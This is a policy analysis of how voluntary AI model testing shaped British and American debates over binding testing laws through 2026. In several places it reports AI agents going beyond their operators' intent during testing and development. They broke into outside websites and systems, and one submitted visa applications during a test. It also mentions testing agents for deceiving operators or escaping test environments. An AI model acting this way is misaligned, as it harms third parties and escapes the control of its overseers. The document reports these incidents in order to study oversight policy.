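Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Sarah Olney, a Liberal Democrat MP, quoted the pledge in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill to be further delayed* (2025). After Labour won, the King's Speech of 17 July 2024 set out the government's plans for legislation in more cautious terms. Deniston, Edwards and Bond reported in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and that the accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, promised a consultation "shortly".

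Accounts of the planned law differed. Kyle had spoken of requiring developers to release their safety data. In September 2024 the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) cited press reports that the bill would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn UK AISI into an arm's-length public body, with some independence from ministers. By February 2025 journalists were describing a duty to submit models to the institute for testing. The government never published a draft, so outsiders could not check which account was right.

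In November 2024 Kyle said he would legislate within the next year, according to Jackson. In January 2025 the government repeated the plan, telling a Commons committee that AI needed its own legislation and again promising to consult shortly. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) reports that the government also intended to put UK AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its *voluntary* work with developers. Ministers may have meant only to give UK AISI a permanent mandate, which a statute can do without giving it any power to demand access to a model.

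The bill slipped a month later. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* reported that three Labour sources said it would not appear before the summer. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reported that one senior Labour source had told the Guardian there were "no hard proposals", while another said ministers had had a bill ready before Christmas. In June 2025 the Guardian reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. When Liz Kendall replaced him that September, the consultation had still not begun. Olney had asked in Parliament for a date and received a general statement about regulators.

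The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, contained no standalone AI bill, as Jones (2026) noted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*. None of the 37 bills the government announced dealt with AI and copyright, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026). One of the bills would let companies try out AI products under temporarily relaxed rules.

Pressure for a law grew that summer, after AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI went beyond what their operators had intended during tests and development work. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, responded on 7 September with a written statement to Parliament. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) listed £115 million for biosecurity and incident response, along with new security guidance, but proposed no duty to submit models for testing. A week later, in *Human Rights and the Regulation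 of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called the law on AI "patchy and confused" and demanded immediate action.

Narayan's own position was unclear. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), he said around the time of Labour's autumn conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Days later, in a speech published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

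On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee named the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of ten gaps in British AI policy (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). But on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026). Days earlier, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for such testing to become the norm.

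### Explanations for the delay

**Relations with the United States** are the explanation that best fits the timing of the delay. The government still wanted a law in mid-January 2025. Donald Trump took office on 20 January, and in February his vice president, JD Vance, attacked "excessive regulation" at an AI summit in Paris, where Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the final declaration. That month anonymous Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers were holding the bill back to please the new administration. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons technology committee, said her committee had asked the science minister whether criticism from Vance and Elon Musk explained the bill's delay. No minister publicly confirmed that it did.

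Ministers also wanted investment and growth. The source who said a bill had been ready told the Guardian that ministers feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The technology department came close to saying this openly when it told the newspaper it was refining its proposals to "incentivise innovation and investment". But much of the investment ministers wanted was American, so this motive is hard to separate from the first. City AM reported that the British ambassador in Washington had drafted plans to make Britain the main hub for American AI investment.

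The copyright dispute explains the second postponement better than the first. The government had proposed letting AI companies train models on copyrighted work, and the creative industries and the Daily Mail were campaigning against it. Once Kyle decided to cover copyright in the same bill, a testing duty for a handful of companies had to wait until the much larger copyright dispute was settled. But the dispute doesn't fully explain the delay, because ministers could have gone back to the narrow bill in 2026 and chose not to.

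By autumn 2026 ministers were mostly arguing that Britain could achieve little alone. They rejected a legal "kill switch" for dangerous AI because the same systems would remain available elsewhere, according to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Corbett (2026) reported in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* that Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away. Andy Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, planned to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to develop a global code.

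This argument works better against a kill switch than against testing. Switching a model off in Britain does not stop copies running abroad. But if UK AISI finds a flaw before release and the developer fixes it, users in every country benefit.

Narayan also argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the infrastructure to build it and copyright law made training a frontier language model there illegal. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said this was "overstating the position". Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on their work without a licence, but this is not a ban on training. Even if Narayan were right, his argument would not cover models that companies train in California and sell in Britain.

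### Did ministers cite good voluntary access?

Ministers were pleased with the voluntary system. When Narayan welcomed a UK AISI report on its work, he praised "working directly with developers to test leading systems", as quoted in Computer Weekly. He did not offer this as a reason against changing the law. In their main statements of 2024 and early 2025, ministers had treated the voluntary arrangement as a basis for legislation.

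In December 2026, Reynolds told the BBC that the problem with a legal step would be if Britain "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. He may have meant that British businesses would be unable to use the newest models, or that UK AISI would no longer see them before release. According to Constantin, the Guardian separately reported that officials feared the institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

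If Reynolds shared that fear, voluntary access was one of his reasons for opposing a law. British officials valued the testing so highly that they did not want to risk losing it, whereas opponents of SB 1047 in California presented cooperation with government testers as part of a better approach than the bill.

### What companies asked for

Little of the lobbying over the British bill is public, partly because the government never published a draft for companies to object to. The most detailed document with industry involvement is the Tony Blair Institute's position paper of September 2024. Its contributors included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and policy staff from Microsoft, Meta and Scale AI, alongside academics and researchers from non-profits. Contributors did not necessarily endorse every point, so the paper is weak evidence of what any one company wanted.

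The paper accepted a narrow bill with binding duties for well-resourced developers, and warned that the companies' promises might be insufficient. But it advised ministers not to rush, not to write the existing commitments straight into an act of Parliament, and not to make UK AISI a regulator. It suggested early 2025 as the ideal time to introduce the bill, after the American election and before the European Union finished its Code of Practice, but ministers postponed the bill at that time.

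Marc Warner, chief executive of the British company Faculty AI, responded similarly to the 2024 King's Speech, calling tighter rules for frontier systems sensible but warning against overreach, BusinessCloud reported. Neither document shows a frontier developer asking ministers to drop the testing duty or threatening to stop cooperating with UK AISI. Companies may have said more in private meetings, but there is much less public evidence in Britain than in California that they used voluntary testing to forestall binding rules.

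### Would a legal duty damage cooperation?

The Tony Blair Institute argued that UK AISI was useful because developers trusted it as a technical body, and that regulatory powers would undermine this trust. Parliament can require a company to provide a model, but would struggle to make its staff speak frankly about it. Suppose a developer's engineers suspect that their next model is unusually good at hacking, but cannot prove it. If UK AISI can only give advice, they may tell its testers where to look. If it can also fine the company, the company's lawyers will want to check every message first, and may hand over only what the statute requires.

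Developers also worry about espionage and leaks if many countries demand access to unreleased models. The incident during UK AISI's testing in 2026 makes that worry more credible, though the institute stopped the relevant work, investigated and tightened its security.

Companies might even withdraw products from Britain. In early 2025 the government ordered Apple to give security officials a way into encrypted iCloud data. Apple removed end-to-end encryption for British users rather than comply, according to Computing. But Apple kept selling phones there, and the order would have weakened its product, whereas a testing duty need not change a model.

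Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. A developer that refused a compulsory test would then lose its British customers. It is uncertain whether that loss would make it comply. The Tony Blair Institute thought Britain should be realistic about its bargaining power, since most frontier development happens elsewhere.

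Supporters of a legal duty to provide access reply that access a company can withdraw is least reliable when it matters most, because a developer has the strongest reason to skip an outside test when its model is alarming or a rival is about to launch. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly said that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when the government and the company disagree about a model's safety.

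In September 2026, UK AISI lost access to new American models after the Trump administration asked developers to withhold them until US agencies had completed their own reviews. The interruption lasted 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The administration then reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

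A British statute would not have bound the White House, and US-based developers might have followed the administration's wishes anyway. But the administration had only made a request, so a legal duty in Britain would have given the developers grounds to refuse. The episode also weakens the officials' case against a regulator. Holding off on a testing law was supposed to protect Britain's access, but Britain still lost it.

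One way to reduce the conflict is to separate the tester from the enforcer. The Tony Blair Institute suggested that UK AISI could report on whether companies complied while ministers or another body imposed penalties. The campaign group ControlAI wants UK AISI itself to become a regulator with enforcement powers. If the roles were separate, a company could be fined for refusing access but not for what the testers found, so it would keep more of its reason to be candid. Separating them would not satisfy the officials in the Guardian's report, who feared the effect of any new regulator.

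In his October speech, Narayan compared UK AISI to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which Parliament created because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone able to enforce them. He wanted to show that expert institutions matter as well as laws. The comparison also unintentionally supports a legal duty to give access, because the inspectors had a legal right to enter mills and UK AISI has no such right to examine models.

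### When several causes point the same way

The claim that voluntary testing delayed Britain's AI bill is difficult to establish, because American pressure, the wish for investment and the copyright dispute could each have delayed it alone. Even if ministers were pleased with voluntary testing, they might still have postponed the bill for those other reasons.

UK AISI was already testing models by agreement in July 2024 and January 2025, when the government still said it wanted a law, so voluntary testing was compatible with planning to legislate. This timing suggests that the change of administration in Washington, rather than the testing, explains why the plan slipped in February. Testing may have made the delay easier to accept, since ministers knew that someone was examining the models in the meantime, but none of them gave that reason.

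The evidence from December 2026 is stronger. If fear of losing early access helped to persuade Reynolds, then voluntary testing did make a law less likely. The reason would be that the government depended on developers' goodwill for its knowledge of their models and thought a law might put that at risk. In the economists' models, voluntary action instead works by reducing what a law would add.

Still, the officials were unnamed and the report of their fear is second-hand. It also appeared 22 months after the first postponement, so it is weak evidence of why the bill was delayed in 2025. It doesn't support the claim about motive either, because there is no public evidence that developers offered access to make the government dependent on it.

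Testing has also strengthened the case for a law. When Narayan told Parliament how quickly the danger was growing, he cited UK AISI's finding that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. MPs who want a statutory duty would have had less evidence for it without the institute's access to models.

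## Voluntary testing in the United States federal debate, 2025 to 2026

British ministers promised a testing law and then held it back. The Trump administration expanded voluntary testing, wrote it into an executive order and disclaimed any power to make it compulsory. Members of both parties drafted bills that went further, but Congress had passed none of them by 6 December 2026. Voluntary testing may have helped to stop them, but Congress may have failed to act for other reasons.

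### How CAISI came to test five developers' models

In 2025 Donald Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which ended the federal requirement to report red-team results. The voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed with US AISI in August 2024 remained in effect. The administration turned the institute into CAISI and shifted its focus from safety research to standards and national security, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*.

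On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms. CAISI evaluates models before and after release and does research with the companies. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies may take part, and testing can happen in classified settings. By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

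CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies the renegotiated agreements as the 2024 ones with OpenAI and Anthropic.

The announcement mentions an expectation of "voluntary product improvements" but no minimum period of access, no duty to submit every model and no consequence for a bad result.

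The Next Web called the programme "a prophylactic against oversight", meaning that companies cooperate in exchange for freedom to govern themselves. The article quotes no company to support this claim about motive. It concedes that the administration's preference for light regulation weakened the threat of a law, which would have given companies less reason to try to prevent one. The article's other explanation is Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking ability had alarmed officials in April.

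### The order Trump cancelled and the one he signed

After Mythos, the White House drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) analysed a leaked version. That draft would have ruled out any compulsory licence and invited developers to give the government access to powerful models up to 90 days before release. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in the MAGA movement urged Trump to make testing mandatory.

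The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony on 21 May, then called it off about three hours beforehand. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and xAI's Elon Musk spoke to the president in the hours before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Accounts differ on how much this mattered. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reported that the three persuaded the White House to drop the order. A source told Axios the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) gave Sacks the leading role. These accounts rely on anonymous sources, and Axios did not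 report what Zuckerberg or Musk told the president. OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor's source, so the developers were divided.

Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary system could become licensing in practice. This is nearly the reverse of the forestalling hypothesis. A developer that saw voluntary testing as protection against a law should have welcomed an order that offered testing and disclaimed licensing. The order's opponents seem to have feared that voluntary testing would lead to compulsory testing. Musk's company had signed its agreement with CAISI only two weeks earlier, which suggests that a developer can accept informal testing and still resist a formal process that officials could tighten later.

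Trump signed a revised order on 2 June without a ceremony (PBS, *Trump signs executive order*). The revision cut the window from 90 days to 30. The Washington Times (2026) reported that industry had worried about product delays and whether companies could still share models with allied governments for testing. If those complaints caused the change, companies weakened a voluntary scheme by lobbying against it directly, without needing to cite tests they had already allowed.

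The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which models counted as "covered frontier models". In the same period, agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to those models.

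The 30 days are counted back from the date when a developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", not from its public release. If a developer planned to share a model with a group of banks on 1 September and with everyone on 1 October, the government could have access from 2 August, two months before the public. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would also be within the order's terms.

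The order is narrower than CAISI's agreements because it covers only models with advanced hacking abilities. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The order also puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge, and gives NIST, CAISI's parent body, a consulting role.

Under the order's disclaimer, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. An agency therefore cannot use the order as its authority to create such a requirement, though Congress still could. In a social media post quoted in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026), the White House denied conducting any oversight of AI models.

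Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials met the 1 August deadline for the framework but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Legislators without access to the framework could not judge whether it made a testing law unnecessary.

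### Why the president probably could not compel testing

*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), published the day CAISI announced its new agreements, examined whether the president could order developers to submit their models. Dean Ball had criticised the secrecy of the 2024 agreements and had since worked as a White House AI adviser.

The most likely legal basis for requiring safety tests was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Biden had used for his reporting requirement. Its first title lets the president make companies give priority to defence contracts, but a safety test is not a contract to supply anything. The third title provides incentives, such as loan guarantees, to produce critical goods. The seventh lets the government gather information from companies, such as by taking testimony or inspecting their books. Ball and Frazier thought this power was meant to help administer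 the rest of the act and did not clearly cover forcing a company to hand over a model.

They dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act more quickly, because the government would have to stretch the wording of either statute further than courts would probably accept. They acknowledged that nobody could settle the question until the administration set out its own legal theory.

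They proposed instead that developers voluntarily accept a testing period of two or three weeks before release. They told developers that a voluntary framework was "the one most likely to keep a mandatory one off the table", which is an explicit statement of the forestalling strategy. But neither writer spoke for a developer, and they were recommending the strategy rather than reporting that any company had adopted it.

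Legal doubt explains why an executive order had to be voluntary, but not why the administration did not ask Congress for the power to require testing.

### What Congress proposed before September

The administration's main legislative aim was to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an order on a national AI framework, and the Justice Department later intervened in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, according to Pillsbury (2026).

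Two days after the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the bill would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws about their use. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks, much as California requires, and could owe up to $1 million a day for violations.

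Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected that the draft turned the minimum requirements set by state laws into a federal maximum. The draft would appeal to developers because it would give them a single set of rules similar to ones they already followed. It is therefore a better example of preempting state laws with a modest federal statute than of using voluntary testing to avoid a statute.

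On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which grew out of the draft. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) says that a developer's duties would increase with its size. The largest developers would have to hire independent verifiers, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess their governance, monitoring and safeguards. From Restrepo's description, this work seems closer to Illinois's audits than to adversarial testing of an unreleased model.

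Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, already had a bill to compel testing. S. 2938 would create a programme in the Energy Department to test advanced AI, including for loss of human control, and require developers to take part before deploying such a system. Hawley treated voluntary testing as a reason to legislate. He told Roll Call he was glad that the administration was "doing some of this informally" but wanted to "firm it up" (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

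### The summer's incidents

During the summer, AI agents still in testing or development broke into outside websites and systems. In September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human survival. Hawley and Blumenthal responded with a letter demanding a vote on their bill. They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

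Senate Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that they might introduce it the following week. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) reported that, according to people close to the talks, an Anthropic researcher's resignation had largely motivated the bill.

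The senators were considering more than disclosure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises terms that Reuters obtained, under which developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts to verify and test models, but the negotiators had not agreed on who should run the tests.

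By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the parties had not reached agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. In that article and in Roll Call's, the senators attributed the delay to disagreement between the parties and a crowded calendar. Neither article quotes a negotiator saying that CAISI's testing had made the bill less urgent.

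House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate" and did not need the government to tell them to slow down. This was one of the few times a leading legislator cited the industry's ability to restrain itself as a reason not to act. But Johnson was responding to calls to slow AI development and did not mention outside testing. He also argued that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China, an objection that would apply whether or not anyone tested the models.

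Trump called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. The June order warned against "overly burdensome regulation". Together, these statements made the administration's case for voluntary standards, which was that existing law could deal with wrongdoing and new duties would slow companies down. Existing law may punish a company after a break-in, but it does not give a tester access to the model beforehand.

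On 16 September twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, arguing that voluntary agreements were not enough. The signatories of the letter, published by ARI (2026), included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, as well as AI safety groups. They credited companies with progress on transparency but wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted the government to set enforceable standards with mandatory, independent audits, and wanted states to remain free to go further.

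The letter makes a good case that outsiders need a right to see models. But compulsory testing before release might not have prevented the summer's incidents, since several happened while companies were still testing or building the systems. The signatories partly anticipated this by asking for more examination before internal deployment as well as before public release.

### New promises and stronger bills

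The White House responded with another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Its commitments included internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

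The accord did not stop the Senate bill, because the talks had already stalled before the companies signed the accord. Senators might have felt less pressure because they expected the accord, since Johnson had announced two weeks earlier that he and Trump would summon AI leaders to the White House. No senator is known to have given that reason.

In early December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The promise remained voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could keep its promise even if its auditor reported months later.

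Earlier in 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, co-sponsored a bill to give NIST's AI centre a permanent legal basis and have it develop *voluntary* testing standards. Her framework of 7 October, described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), went further. It called for NIST to set standards, for the government and third parties to test models continuously, and for independent auditors to confirm that developers complied. An aide suggested that government experts could test whether models can help with weapons, while outside groups tested whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. Cantwell left penalties for later negotiation.

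The November elections gave Democrats control of Congress from January 2027. By 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI, and the Thune draft was not among them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although Trahan's original FRONTIER Act had included the three-year preemption.

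| Proposal | Would it compel outside testing? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | It would compel outside assessment of the largest developers' safeguards and governance | Trahan had revised it |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Yes, through independent verifiers, but without binding federal safety standards | Obernolte was still talking to Trahan but had not formally joined |
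| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes, through the Energy Department | Its sponsors had sought a vote in September, and Congress had not enacted it |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Klobuchar wanted it to, but negotiators disagreed about who should test | No bill had emerged from the stalled talks |
| Cantwell framework | Yes, by the government and third parties | Principles without bill text, though Cantwell could chair the committee from January |
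| SAFE AI Act | Yes, by government evaluators placed inside companies | Bipartisan discussion draft in the House |
| MONITOR Act | Yes, through independent verifiers, with approval required before release | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat |

Any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed, so developers would probably still be testing under voluntary agreements well into 2028, even if the new Congress passed the bill quickly.

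### Whether government or industry chose the voluntary form

The administration had its own reasons to keep testing voluntary. It lacked a secure legal basis for requiring tests, and Trump opposed regulation so strongly that he at first rejected even an order for voluntary testing. In September he complained that the industry's leaders were asking for rules that would ruin them. If he described them correctly, he was refusing a law that some developers said they wanted. The government's preference therefore explains why testing was voluntary better than a common industry strategy does.

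Companies still influenced the result. Zuckerberg and Musk apparently helped to delay the order, and the version that followed gave testers a third as much time. But developers did not act together, and those that resisted were trying to limit voluntary testing rather than offering more of it to avoid a law.

Officials also made refusal risky. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In October the administration's new AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force took its first action because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications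 during a test.

Hashim and colleagues thought the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. If the government can already obtain most of what a licence would give it, a developer's cooperation is weak evidence that it is trying to avoid a licensing law. The developer may instead be trying to stay on good terms with an administration that can hurt it in other ways.

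The incidents changed the content of the bills more than they changed votes. Before the summer, the leading House proposal consisted mainly of published frameworks and a pause on state laws, and Cantwell was backing voluntary standards. By December there were several proposals for compulsory testing with power to block a release. The election may explain part of this shift, especially the loss of the preemption clause, because Democrats expecting a majority had less need to concede anything to Republicans. But Cantwell published her framework before the election, and Hawley and Blumenthal cited the incidents directly.

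Voluntary testing may have reassured these legislators at first, but it no longer did after agents from companies with testing agreements broke into other people's systems. Trump and Johnson still opposed new legal duties, and their opposition is enough to explain why no law passed in 2026.

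## Developers that ask for binding testing and transparency rules

Anthropic offered to support an amended SB 1047 in 2024, and by autumn 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published plans for federal rules. These requests are the best evidence against the claim that developers let outsiders test their models to avoid binding regulation, because a developer with that motive would not be expected to ask for a law. But the requests differ greatly in what they would oblige the company to do. Some would require only disclosure, some would require testing, and some express support for regulation in principle without endorsing a bill.

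### Anthropic's letters on SB 1047

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support SB 1047 as drafted but would if legislators made all the changes it wanted. It said the law should give the private sector incentives to manage catastrophic risks because existing ones were inadequate.

Anthropic accepted three duties for companies whose models cost more than $100 million to train. These companies would have to publish a safety and security protocol and be honest about whether they followed it. If a weakness in the protocol contributed to a catastrophe, they would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

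Many of the bill's opponents feared liability most. Anthropic argued that a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using its product, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse and so has a duty to try. A company that mainly wanted to avoid costly laws would have had little reason to volunteer for that duty.

Anthropic also asked legislators to remove parts of the bill, above all most enforcement before harm occurs. The July text let the state sue over an inadequate protocol even if nobody had been hurt. Under Anthropic's proposal, companies would decide what their protocols contained, and the state could act before harm occurred only if a developer failed to publish or carry out its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. Anthropic also wanted to abolish the planned state AI division, drop whistleblower rules covering contractors, and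 extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days.

Even with these changes, the bill would not have required outside testing. If a developer had published a protocol of a few quick tests by its own staff and followed it, the state could have acted only once a catastrophe was imminent or had happened.

Anthropic cited its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy both to support a binding requirement and to limit it. It had applied the policy to two product launches and found the burden reasonable, so it argued for requiring something similar of every large developer. But the first launch had exposed many ambiguities in the policy, which Anthropic gave as a reason not to let the state prescribe what such policies contain. Citing a voluntary policy to get a weaker duty is close to what the use claim describes, although this was an internal policy and not a record of outside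 tests. Anthropic mentioned outside testing only when it asked to correct wording that might have kept external testers away from a model until the developer had tested it.

Legislators made many of the changes. On 21 August Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was "not certain of this". The letter (Anthropic, 2024) did not ask him to sign the bill. Anthropic worried that a state agency could set binding requirements for the compulsory audits, and that the attorney general could still seek court orders before any harm occurred, but it thought the burdens would probably be manageable. The main opponents had ignored the audits in their late letters, so Anthropic, the developer most sympathetic to the bill, was the one that questioned its provision for outside scrutiny.

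OpenAI wrote the same day that regulating frontier models should be left to the federal government. Anthropic agreed that this might be best in theory but doubted that Congress would act in time. Eight days later, Anthropic signed its testing agreement with US AISI. It had already told the governor that a binding state law was probably worth having, so the agreement is hard to explain as an attempt to stop that law.

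### Support for laws that passed, and for one that did not

Elon Musk, who owns xAI, endorsed SB 1047 more clearly than Anthropic did. On 26 August 2024 he posted that California should "probably" pass the bill and said he had favoured regulating AI for more than 20 years. The bill would have applied to xAI if the company trained a large enough model. But Musk was also suing OpenAI, which opposed the bill, and his post did not commit xAI to anything.

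That November, Amodei told a gathering of AI safety experts in San Francisco that mandatory testing of powerful systems would be needed within the next year or so (Miller, 2024, *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*). He endorsed compulsory testing in principle, without referring to a specific bill.

The laws that Anthropic backed the following year did not require testing. It endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, ten days after the Appropriations Committee approved a version that apparently no longer included audits. The law requires Anthropic to follow its published safety plan but not to give outside testers access to its models. New York's RAISE Act does not require outside testing either. Illinois's SB 315, which both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed, adds an annual compliance audit.

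In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives two explanations for this modesty. He writes that transparency laws were "not enough" but seemed to be all that was possible. He also writes that transparency was the right approach at the time, because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take and a detailed law might have missed the worst of them. Neither explanation fits easily with his November 2024 statement that compulsory testing was about a year away. He may have changed his mind about the timing, or decided that asking for more would achieve nothing under the Trump administration.

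### What the 2026 proposals would require

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, calls for compulsory CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before release, once CAISI has enough staff and expertise. Large developers would also have to pay for annual audits and undergo periodic technical assessments by organisations that CAISI had certified.

However, CAISI could not block a release. The developer would make that decision, but would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, for instance because of a staff shortage, the developer could release the model without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) concludes that this makes the "mandatory" evaluation closer to an advisory one. The requirement would also bind developers least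 when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it runs late, which would keep the evaluation meaningful without letting officials delay a product indefinitely.

Anthropic followed on 10 June with Amodei's essay and a detailed framework. The framework (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Each developer would have to start engaging an independent evaluator regularly within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would examine the developer's most capable models, read its unredacted risk report and say in a published review whether it agreed with the report.

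These terms would change current practice more than OpenAI's would. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information, but could otherwise publish their concerns, including concerns about how the developer had treated them. OpenAI's existing contracts let it approve what testers publish. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

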